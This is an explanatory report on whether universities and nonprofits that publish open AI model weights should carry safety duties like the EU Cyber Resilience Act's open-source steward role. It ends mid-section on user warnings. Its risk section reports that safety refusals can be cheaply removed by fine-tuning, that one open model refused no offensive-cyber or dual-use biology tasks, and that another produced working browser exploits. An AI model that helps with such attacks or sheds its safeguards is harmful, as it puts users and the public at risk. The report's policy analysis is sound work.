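# The open-source steward role as a model for safety duties on non-commercial AI releases

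## Which AI releases are at issue, and why might they need duties?

Universities, research institutes and nonprofits publish AI models that anyone can download and run for free. Some of these models are now capable enough that someone could use them to cause harm, and it is unclear who should be responsible for their safety. The publisher earns nothing from the release, often does not know who is using the model, and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

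The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The full set of duties falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever places a product on the EU market under its own name. Organisations that maintain free software without selling it are instead treated as open-source software stewards, which have only a few duties and which authorities cannot fine. AI law has no such role so far. Whether it needs one depends first on what non-commercial bodies release and how much harm those releases could do.

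### What a release contains

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are learned in training. Anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the weights as the part that defines how a model behaves and as the product of a very resource-intensive process.

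A company that sells access to a model through a website keeps the weights on its own servers. It can log requests, refuse some of them, close an abuser's account and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model in private, copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves.

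Open AI releases vary in how much they make public. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and keeps "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that other people can replicate or study the work. Some releases fall between the two. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Most well-known releases are at the less open end. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

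This matters for duties because the risks and benefits come from different parts of a release. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and has little use for a description of the training data, while finding out why a model behaves badly also requires the data and code. A university that publishes everything therefore creates roughly the same opportunity for misuse as a company that publishes only the same weights, but it gives outside researchers much more to work with.

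### Who publishes models without selling them

The Swiss case is the best documented. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre build the Apertus family of language models on a public supercomputer in Lugano. They released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino already uses the first version to translate sensitive government documents, and that a Basel news outlet runs it in its newsroom. It also quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

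The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi made a larger release, K2 Horizon, on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). It released six models with their weights, code, training data and methods, and calls them the largest fully open models in history. Middle East AI News reported that companies including AWS and Cerebras hosted K2 Horizon from the start. A model that a university gives away can therefore be available through a commercial service on its first day.

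The main non-commercial publisher in the United States is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Ai2 presented its current flagship in *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and updated it the following month. It announced its newest language models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. It made them small so that researchers can study how models learn without much computing power.

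Ai2 also shows how fragile these publishers can be. GeekWire counted at least ten former staff who had moved to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. It also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a major funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, expects to favour practical applications over open foundation models, although the fund says its strategy is still under development. Even so, a five-year, $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia continues, according to GeekWire, and the Olmo team's new research lead told Ai2 that more large-scale training is on the way. But anyone who gives such a publisher duties that last for years has to allow for the chance that the people who understand the model will have left.

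The Chinese releases look different because the institutes behind them improved a company's open weights and did not pay for the most expensive stage of training. *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (Zhao Guangli, 2026), a news report on six models newly posted to China's national supercomputing network, describes two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. The laboratory built one of them, Atria Dawn Preview, an agent model for research and engineering work, on GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai. The report also covers Nex-N2.5, from a project that the Shanghai Innovation Institute started. Its largest version is a DeepSeek model that was trained further.

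EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of an online community of volunteers, published the Pythia models in 2023, and researchers still use them. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research nonprofit in California, published Evo 2, which models DNA sequences instead of human language.

| Releaser | Legal form and backing | Main open releases | Size and origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Public universities and a national computing centre | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026), Apache 2.0 licence plus a use policy | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters; 19 trillion and 17 trillion training tokens |
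| MBZUAI | University in the United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon (September 2026), Apache 2.0 licence | Six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters |
| Ai2 | US 501(c)(3) nonprofit; Fund for Science and Technology, National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Olmo 3.1 (December 2025); Olmicro (November 2026) | Olmicro: five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Atria Dawn Preview and Intern-S2 (2026) | Atria Dawn: further training of GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters |
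| Nex-AGI | Project of the Shanghai Innovation Institute | Nex-N2.5 (2026) | Largest version: further training of a DeepSeek model, 1.6 trillion parameters |
| EleutherAI | US nonprofit | Pythia (2023) | Suite of models in several sizes, for research |
| Arc Institute | US nonprofit | Evo 2 | Model of DNA sequences |

The Apache 2.0 licence in the table is a standard permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work if they keep the notice. MENA Startup Digest's *MBZUAI Launches Six-Model K2 Horizon AI Suite With 375B Flagship* reports that it covers K2 Horizon's training data and methods as well as the weights. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, requires users to accept an acceptable-use policy as well as the licence, and to share their username and email address.

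Relying on such terms for safety would be a mistake. Lambert points out that courts have not tested many of the custom conditions that developers attach to open models. Özcan and colleagues give an example of how little these conditions may achieve. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its open models for military purposes.

### Estimating the computing behind a model

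Regulators often use the computing that went into a model as a rough sign of how capable it is. There is a simple rule of thumb for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word). The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more operations.

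The first Apertus 70B had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, so:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team trained the same model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which brought its total training compute to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 70% of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model of the same size would pass that threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens.

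K2 Horizon may be closer. If all 375 billion parameters of the largest model are active for every token, it would reach 10²⁵ with about 4.4 trillion tokens, around a quarter of what the Swiss used for Apertus. But many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token, and then N should count only those. The largest Nex-N2.5 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token, so by this formula training it takes less computation per token than training Apertus.

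The formula is even less useful for derivative models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory started from the finished GLM-5.2, so its own compute covers only the extra training, but the model it published also benefits from all the compute Z.ai used. Low compute use therefore doesn't indicate a weak model, and the non-commercial bodies that use the least compute may be publishing the most capable models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

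Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November). Raschka adds that the developers of closed models may have had equally strong models in private before releasing them, in which case the true gap is wider.

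Open models are further behind on cyberattack skills. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its research findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

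The smaller figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions, plausibly because developers tune their models to the public tests, knowingly or not. Even if the gap is eight to ten months, an ability that only closed models have today is likely to be available for download within a year.

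Every open model in the estimates by Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI comes from a company. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) observed more broadly, in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, that well-capitalised private companies had trained all the strongest and most-used open models. In May 2025, one of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a comparable Olmo model.

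Most non-commercial models that public bodies train from scratch are well behind the leading models. Swiss AI compares Apertus 1.5 only with other models of similar size. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that Apertus had passed four million downloads in its first year but was still held back by weaknesses on key tasks. K2 Horizon is much larger and may well do better, but its size alone doesn't show that it does.

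Of the non-commercial releases, the derivative models best deserve the label "frontier-adjacent", because they are weaker than the strongest models but close enough to raise some of the same safety questions. Zhao reports that Atria Dawn Preview took the top score on five of sixteen benchmarks of research, engineering and digital work, and that the Nex-N2.5 models beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models, on some benchmarks and trail them on others. The Shanghai laboratory's other release, Intern-S2, matches Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro on advanced mathematics and does well at understanding and designing biological molecules.

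### The case for duties

The most concrete evidence of danger is in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes for security flaws, which can be visible to everyone before users receive them because Firefox is developed in the open. The attacks needed a single click from the victim. A criminal group could easily afford this, and because the model's weights are public, the group could run it on its own machines, where nobody would notice.

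Closed models have similar skills, but their owners can make them refuse dangerous requests, which open models often do not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks or the dual-use-biology tasks, which involve knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 is a company's product, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory built Atria Dawn on it. The laboratory's extra training may have changed how the model responds to such requests, for better or worse, and a duty to test it and disclose the results would make any change public.

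Another problem is that once people have downloaded a model, its publisher can't recall it, as a carmaker can recall a car with faulty brakes, or send out an update, as a software company can. The Swiss team has run into a mild form of this. When someone asks it to delete personal data, it can remove the data from later versions. It strongly advises users to download fresh weights every six months, but users who don't will keep the old ones.

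Refusals trained into a model are also fragile after release. Özcan and colleagues explain that people can remove them by fine-tuning, cheaply and with little effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often failed to detect the problem. A publisher therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, when no one else can act, which is an argument for placing duties on it at that point.

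As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. They warn against treating this as evidence of safety, since the models' abilities are growing quickly and the first clear sign of danger could be a disaster. That seems right, although one could say the same about a technology that never hurt anyone. The Firefox experiment is better evidence because it does not depend on guesses about future models, and the weights involved are already public.

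### The case against

The main objection concerns marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Someone who wants to attack Firefox users can already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they have no reason to choose Apertus. On this reasoning, the Swiss release adds almost no danger, and a duty on two Swiss universities would take up researchers' time without making Firefox users safer.

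As a second reason for calm, Tan and colleagues argue that most people cannot do anything with a large model's weights without expensive hardware and engineering. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people most worth worrying about, such as organised criminals and hostile states, can pay for hardware. Costs also fall quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

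Open models also have benefits to weigh against these risks, and non-commercial publishers do especially well at providing them. Ai2 reported in November 2026 that outside researchers had used its published data and code to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge in its models, and to trace where the models' reasoning abilities came from. Outsiders could not do all of this with only the weights, let alone with a closed model. EPFL's researchers have used Apertus as one of the foundations for an open framework for medical language models. Mozilla gives examples from places that commercial developers tend to neglect, such as East Africa, where farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The total value of such benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open models, so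 they had to reason from figures for open science and open-source software.

If duties make publishing too burdensome, bodies like Ai2 may publish less, or withhold the data and code that make their models useful to safety researchers. A large company can hire a compliance team, but Ai2 has just lost much of its flagship team and may lose a funder's support for the kind of model the duties would cover.

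The marginal-risk argument is a good one for Apertus but weaker as a general rule, because every publisher can make it by pointing to the others. It also depends on companies continuing to give away their best models, and Tan and colleagues note that a company like Meta can stop at any time. If several stopped, a university's model could become the strongest one available for download without having changed.

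The comparison that makes Apertus look harmless also works badly for specialised models. Kimi and GLM outperform a university's general chatbot, but a model of DNA or molecular design may have no commercial rival that anyone can download. There is little evidence that such models are actually dangerous, certainly less than there is for cyberattacks, but that is a reason to test them rather than assume the answer.

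A safety duty on Apertus would improve safety very little today. It could help more to put a duty on a biology institute with no commercial competitor, or on a laboratory that retrains a company's 744-billion-parameter model for scientific work and posts the retrained model.

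## Why did the EU create the steward role, and who counts as one?

The European Commission proposed the CRA on 15 September 2022 without a steward role. Under the proposal, an organisation that published software had the full duties of a manufacturer if it supplied the software in the course of a commercial activity. Otherwise, the law did not cover it. Giving the software away did not necessarily exempt the organisation, because EU product law can treat free supply as commercial if it takes place in a business context.

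### The 2022 proposal and the protests

Recital 10 of the Commission's proposal, which *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) reproduces, explained how this test would work for free software. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves.) Free software would stay outside the law if its publisher developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. But the signs of commercial activity included charging for technical support as well as for the software itself, using the software to earn money from other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software.

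On a plain reading of recital 10, some kinds of income could have made a foundation the manufacturer of software it gave away, and the resulting burden could be heavy. This was a problem for foundations that give their software away and pay for the work by other means. ISC (2023), a nonprofit that maintains BIND 9, which helps turn website names into numerical addresses, told the EU that makers of such internet software had found various sources of stable, recurring funding. The Internet Society's *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) argued that much of the software at issue would arguably count as critical, and that some of it would then need an assessment by an outside body.

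The critics mostly accepted the aim of the law. In *The CRA and Open Source Software*, a submission that the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative supported, the think tank OpenForum Europe welcomed the intention behind recital 10 but thought the exemption wouldn't achieve its purpose as drafted. GitHub (2023), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, proposed new wording to limit the law to paid or monetised products, leave out support, consulting and sponsorship, and move the exemption from the recitals into Article 2, which sets the law's scope.

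On 17 April 2023, about a dozen open-source organisations, including Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and The Document Foundation, published the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Eclipse Foundation, 2023). The Eclipse Foundation presented it as a warning about the law's effect on Europe's technological and economic development. The signatories wrote that open-source software made up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, but that the open-source community had had too little say in drafting the law. Liability was a key worry that spring. According to ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*, critics feared that developers would have to answer for flaws in their software, with a "chilling effect" on the industry.

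If most of the code in European products is open source, as the 70% figure suggests, a law that drives away its authors would do a lot of damage, but a law that simply exempts them would leave nobody responsible for the security of most of that code where it is developed.

Several versions of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) had tried to regulate some foundations directly. In *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, the Dutch developer Bert Hubert wrote that he thought this would go badly because free software brings in no money to fund a regulatory department. He proposed instead to change the due diligence clause, which binds companies that build products from free components.

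### What the deal changed

The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 30 November 2023, after another round of protest in July. The text of 20 December already had a softer rule on technical support. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft* (Mitchell, 2024) collects that text's open-source provisions. The table compares recital 10 of the proposal with the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) as adopted.

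| Situation | Recital 10 of the 2022 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Charging for technical support | A possible sign of commercial activity | A possible sign only if the charge does more than recover actual costs |
| Donations | Not mentioned | A possible sign if they exceed costs, but not if there is no intention to make a profit |
| Free software that its publisher does not monetise | No specific rule | Not a commercial activity |
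| Nonprofits that develop free software | Not mentioned | Not a commercial activity if all earnings after costs serve nonprofit aims |
| People who contribute code to someone else's project | Not mentioned | Outside the law |
| Organisations that sustain free software meant for commercial use | No separate role | Stewards |

The Act includes most of the critics' requests in some form. The Eclipse Foundation's director, Mike Milinkovich, was "pleased with the outcome", according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. Hubert told developers in *EU CRA* that if they were not monetising their open-source product, they could stop reading, because the law did not apply to them. That is right for individuals, but the law can apply to an organisation as a steward because it does not monetise its software.

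GitHub did not get the exemption it wanted in Article 2. The rules in the table on support, donations and nonprofits are all in recitals 15 and 18, while the articles define the law's scope only as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". How the law applies to a nonprofit therefore depends heavily on how courts and authorities interpret these explanatory paragraphs.

### The gap that recital 19 names

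A wider exemption made an existing problem worse. Suppose a company sells a router that contains a free encryption library. Under recital 34, the company, as the router's manufacturer, has to take care over the library too, for instance by checking whether it receives regular security updates or appears in a public database of vulnerabilities. If the company finds a flaw, it should tell the library's maintainers, fix it and share the fix where it can.

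But the publisher does not sell the library, so in the legal sense it never reaches the market. A thousand manufacturers might each check the same library, yet its publisher had no obligation even to have a process for handling their reports.

The European Union created the steward role, according to recital 19, because many products that are "published, but not made available on the market" matter a great deal for cybersecurity, and the organisations that support them should have a "light-touch and tailor-made" regime. Stewards do not carry a manufacturer's obligations, so they may not put the CE marking, the manufacturer's sign of conformity, on the software they support.

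So the negotiators combined Hubert's proposal with direct regulation of foundations. They kept the main burden on the companies that sell products and placed a small one on the foundations.

### The definition, piece by piece

Article 3(14) defines a steward as a "legal person, other than a manufacturer", that supports the development of certain free software and keeps it viable. A legal person is an organisation that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a company, a foundation, an association or a university, so an individual cannot be a steward. This leaves many open-source projects without a steward, because most have no company or foundation behind them, as the CRA working group hosted by the Eclipse Foundation acknowledged in a white paper covered in heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

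A commercial company can qualify as a steward, as the French software entrepreneur Stéfane Fermigier points out (2026, in *Cyber Resilience Act*). Recital 19 expressly includes entities that publish free software "in a business context".

The support must be systematic and sustained, which rules out a single grant or a one-off contribution. Recital 19's examples are running a platform where developers work together, hosting source code, governing a project, and steering its development. Hosting seems to count only when an organisation does it as part of sustaining a particular project. Under recital 20, merely hosting software in an open repository does not put it on the market, and the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gave an example of a public package repository that has no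 duties at all. An industry group had asked for a clear exemption for incidental support but did not get one, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

Stewardship also applies product by product. A foundation may be the steward of one project and have no steward duties for another that it hosts but doesn't systematically support. Each product has to qualify as free and open-source software, with public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Fermigier gives the example of a contractor who writes a program for one client and hands it over under a free licence. The program doesn't qualify, despite its licence, because the contractor hasn't published the code.

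The strangest requirement is that the software be "intended for commercial activities", because Recital 19 makes this depend partly on what people other than the publisher do. Software meets the requirement if manufacturers that build it into products they sell also contribute regularly to its development or regularly help to pay for it. A publisher's legal status can therefore change because companies have started to rely on its work, although it could presumably turn down their money and code.

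Finally, a steward "ensures the viability" of the software. Recital 19 says stewards "play a main role" in ensuring viability, which is more realistic because no organisation can guarantee that volunteers will stay. Neither provision defines "viability". A sensible test would be whether the project would be in serious trouble if the organisation withdrew.

The Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., the association behind a well-known Linux desktop, are very probably stewards, according to OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* (2025). In *OSS and the CRA* (2025), OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, gave itself as a possible example, as the steward of the Sigstore project.

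Others are still unsure. After answering questions at a developers' conference in early 2026, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) reassured people that "no one has to become a steward". An organisation can indeed decline to take on a project. But one that already does a steward's work can't avoid the duties by refusing the title, because the European Commission applies them to any legal person that fits the definition.

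### When does free software count as commercial?

The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026, as an annex to Decision C(2026) 5252, after a public consultation from 3 March to 13 April, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Orrick summarises the part on open source in its own *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Commission first identifies who is responsible for a project, meaning the people or organisations that publish the software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Someone who sends in code without controlling these decisions is only a contributor and has no duties. In the March draft, the Commission added that technical permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible. This protects companies and universities whose employees help with other people's projects.

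The responsible person becomes a manufacturer by monetising the software. They can do this by charging for it, or by giving it away and earning money from something else through it. The draft gives the example of a free VPN app (a program that hides a user's internet traffic) whose users can pay for extra servers. Requiring people to hand over personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising before they can use the software also counts as monetising it. Offering training or consultancy separately does not, so long as anyone can get the software without buying them.

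Donations rarely count either. Under the final guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed the product's costs. The exception is a donation that works as a price. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher gives security updates only to donors, and the European Commission concludes that the software is on the market.

The Commission's guidance is more generous than the recitals on both support and donations. Recital 15 treats support fees and donations that exceed costs as possible signs of commercial activity. The guidance lets a publisher sell optional support around a free product, and it largely disregards the amount of donations. The Commission can defend this, since recital 15 also protects donations taken without a profit motive and recital 18 protects unmonetised software in general. Still, a foundation that relies on these points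 depends more on the Commission's interpretation than on the words of the law.

Nonprofits get a further advantage, because what they do with their money matters more than where it comes from. The draft gives the example of a free browser whose publisher earns money from search engines but spends everything left after costs on nonprofit aims. Under the draft, that browser is not on the market, even though the publisher monetises it. The Commission also stretches the text a little here, since recital 18 protects the "development" of free software by nonprofits and the draft applies that protection to publishing it.

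Many software companies sell one edition of a program and give away another, often called the community edition. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who does the same is also the manufacturer of the paid edition but has no duties for the free one.

### Can a manufacturer also be a steward?

Well before the guidance, a member of an open-source community asked on a CRA mailing list, in *CRA discussion topics and activities*, what "other than a manufacturer" meant for a central organisation whose $450,000 budget came from many sources.

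Fermigier found that whether a manufacturer of one product can be the steward of another depends on which language version of the law you read. The English text excludes "a manufacturer", so an organisation that manufactures any product would seem unable to be the steward of another. The French text says "autre que le fabricant" ("other than the manufacturer"), which he takes to mean the manufacturer of the supported software. On that reading, a company can sell one program and be the steward of a different one, but can't hold both roles for the same program. All twenty-four language versions have equal legal force.

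He argues that the guidance goes further than either version, because it lets one company be both manufacturer and steward of effectively the same software. He doesn't mind the result, which suits software companies, but he objects that the most disputed part of the law depends on a non-binding document that the Commission can revise.

There is a good argument for the Commission's reading. Under the strict English reading, a large company that sold cloud software and also published a free library used across the industry would have no manufacturer's duties for the library, because the library is not on the market, and no steward's duties, because the company is a manufacturer of something else. It would have fewer duties for the library than a small foundation would, which would reopen the gap that recital 19 is meant to close.

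If the two editions count as separate products, the fit with the French text is also closer than Fermigier acknowledges. The Commission says explicitly in its draft guidance that they do, and Orrick reports that the final guidance treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct. But the Commission also describes the two editions' code in the draft as almost identical, and a support contract is sometimes the main thing a paying customer gets. Calling the editions two products is possible but a bit strained, and a court could disagree.

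Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. When language versions conflict, it generally looks to the purpose and structure of the law, an approach that probably favours the Commission. Until then, national authorities are likely to follow the guidance, as the Cybersecurity Coalition expects, and open-source organisations are already working on that basis. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* has a flowchart that helps readers tell whether they are a steward, a manufacturer or both.

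The question also arises outside software companies. A university that sells a proprietary program from one department is that program's manufacturer, so on the strict English reading it could not be the steward of an open-source tool from another department.

### Four cases

A volunteer publishes a library under her own name with a donation link, and several companies build it into their products and send her money to keep it going. In its draft guidance, the European Commission considers an almost identical example and concludes that the developer has no duties and that the companies must exercise due diligence. She is not a manufacturer because she does not monetise the library, and she can't be a steward because she is an individual. This is fair to her, but it leaves part of the gap open, since industry may depend on her library as much as on anything a foundation publishes.

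If a nonprofit foundation publishes a component for companies to use in their products and commits to maintaining it, the foundation is the steward, even if it collects membership fees or some of those companies lend it developers. Contributing to the component doesn't make those companies responsible for it, though each is still responsible for its own product.

A company sells an enterprise edition of its database and also maintains a free community edition. It is the manufacturer of the enterprise edition and, under the draft guidance, would be the steward of the community edition. If the company were instead a nonprofit that spent all its surplus on nonprofit aims, the draft would treat it as the steward of both.

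The university group is the hardest to classify. It usually has no legal personality, so any duties would fall on the university. Grants don't make the software commercial, because under recital 18 it doesn't matter how the publisher financed development, and the draft includes an example of a grant-funded nonprofit that is a steward and not a manufacturer. So the university is unlikely to be a manufacturer if it gives the tool away and doesn't monetise it in other ways. Whether it is a steward depends on what happens after publication.

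If the group only posts its code alongside a paper, the university has no duties because nobody provides sustained support. It also has none if the group maintains the tool for years but only other researchers use it, because the tool is then not intended for commercial activities. But suppose the group maintains a tool for analysing medical images, and two scanner manufacturers build it into their machines and start paying for its upkeep each year. The tool now meets the test in recital 19, and if the project depends on the university, the university is probably its steward, even if nobody there set out to serve industry.

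Often a single doctoral student runs such a project, publishes it from a personal account and decides what goes into each release. Under the guidance, the student may then be the one responsible for it, but as an individual would have no duties while the tool stayed free. The university pays the student's salary and perhaps hosts a copy of the code. The Commission left open whether that support is sustained or incidental.

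## What must a steward do, and what follows if it does not?

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) will require every steward to have a written cybersecurity policy and to help the authorities on request. Some stewards will also have to report attacks under the rules that Article 14 sets for manufacturers.

### The cybersecurity policy

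Under Article 24(1), a steward must "put in place and document in a verifiable manner" a policy that fosters secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The policy must cover how a project's developers document, address and fix vulnerabilities. It must also promote sharing information about vulnerabilities within the open-source community and encourage developers to report them voluntarily to the authorities.

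The duty to "foster" security is weak, because it requires a steward to encourage security but not to achieve it. If someone finds a serious vulnerability in a library, that alone doesn't put the steward in breach. A manufacturer in the same position has to bring its product into line with the Act's essential security requirements or withdraw it.

Article 24(1) also lets a steward fit the policy to its "specific nature" and its legal and organisational arrangements, so a small foundation run by volunteers does not need the same policy as a software company with a security team. OpenSSF suggests a short file in the project's code repository. The file should say which projects it covers and whom to contact about a flaw, preferably through a private channel. It could also say how quickly the project will respond, what it counts as a vulnerability, and how long it supports each version.

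A file that gives only a contact address for reporting flaws would probably not satisfy Article 24(1), which covers how the developers will fix flaws and share what they have learned.

The law also fits awkwardly with how open-source projects work. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that it assumes a steward imposes policies on a project. Many projects instead write their own security policies, and the steward provides coordination and servers. The Linux Foundation therefore advises the projects it hosts to write down a policy and follow it. That is sensible, but the legal duty stays with the steward. Volunteers who ignore the policy break no rule of the CRA, so a steward can only persuade them or, in the last resort, withdraw its support.

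### Requests from authorities

Each EU country has a market surveillance authority, which checks products and enforces the CRA. Under Article 24(2), a steward must cooperate with these authorities, at their request, to reduce the risks that free software poses. If an authority asks for the documentation of the steward's cybersecurity policy and gives reasons, the steward must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand. A foundation that works only in English may therefore have to pay for a translation.

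OpenSSF thinks authorities may ask a steward to describe its role and show that it made any required reports, but may not ask for a product risk assessment, a list of the software's components or evidence of secure development practices. If a request exceeds these limits, OpenSSF advises the steward to hand over what is relevant, explain the legal limit, and direct the authority to the companies that sell products containing the software.

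Most of this is convincing, because the excluded documents belong to duties that only manufacturers have. Excluding evidence about development is harder to defend, because a steward's policy must verifiably foster secure development, and an authority can hardly verify that without seeing something of how the developers work. Article 24(2) also contains no list of permitted requests, so during a live attack an authority could reasonably ask a steward for technical help beyond its existing documents.

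### Which attacks a steward must report

The policy and the duty to cooperate apply to every steward. A steward's duty to report an attack depends on what it does for the project, and Article 24(3) sets a different condition for each of two kinds of event.

A steward that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability must report it "to the extent that" the steward is involved in developing the software. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the system owner's permission. A steward doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has used in an attack, however dangerous it is. Recital 68, printed with the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), also excludes flaws that researchers discover through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting.

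A severe incident is a security incident that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or that puts, or could put, malicious code into the product or its users' systems. It need not involve a flaw in the software. A steward must report a severe incident only to the extent that it affects "network and information systems" that the steward provides for the software's development, such as the code repository but not the foundation's payroll system.

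In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission translated these conditions into three levels of support:

- Some stewards look after a project's branding, governance rules, events or donations. They have no reporting duties, because they neither develop the software nor provide systems for developing it.
- Others also provide technical infrastructure, such as code repositories or the keys that developers use to sign releases. They must report severe incidents.
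- A steward that also provides engineers, for instance to review code, manage releases or deal with reports of flaws, must report actively exploited vulnerabilities too.

According to Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper*, the Eclipse Foundation's working group has since built the same three levels into its white paper for stewards. The levels are a useful guide, but the Commission presents each as including the one below, and Article 24 does not. For example, a foundation might employ two of a project's programmers while the project keeps its code on a commercial platform unconnected to the foundation. The foundation would then have to report exploited vulnerabilities but not incidents on that platform.

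The answer can also differ between projects within one foundation, which may employ engineers for one and only hold the trademark of another.

Some official summaries do not distinguish between the two conditions. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, states that stewards must report both kinds of event to the extent that they are involved in development. A foundation that runs a project's servers but writes none of its code could conclude from this that it never has to report anything. Under Article 24(3), however, it would have to report a severe incident on those servers.

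### Must a steward also warn users?

Article 14(8) requires a manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and about anything they can do to protect themselves. How much of this applies to stewards is disputed.

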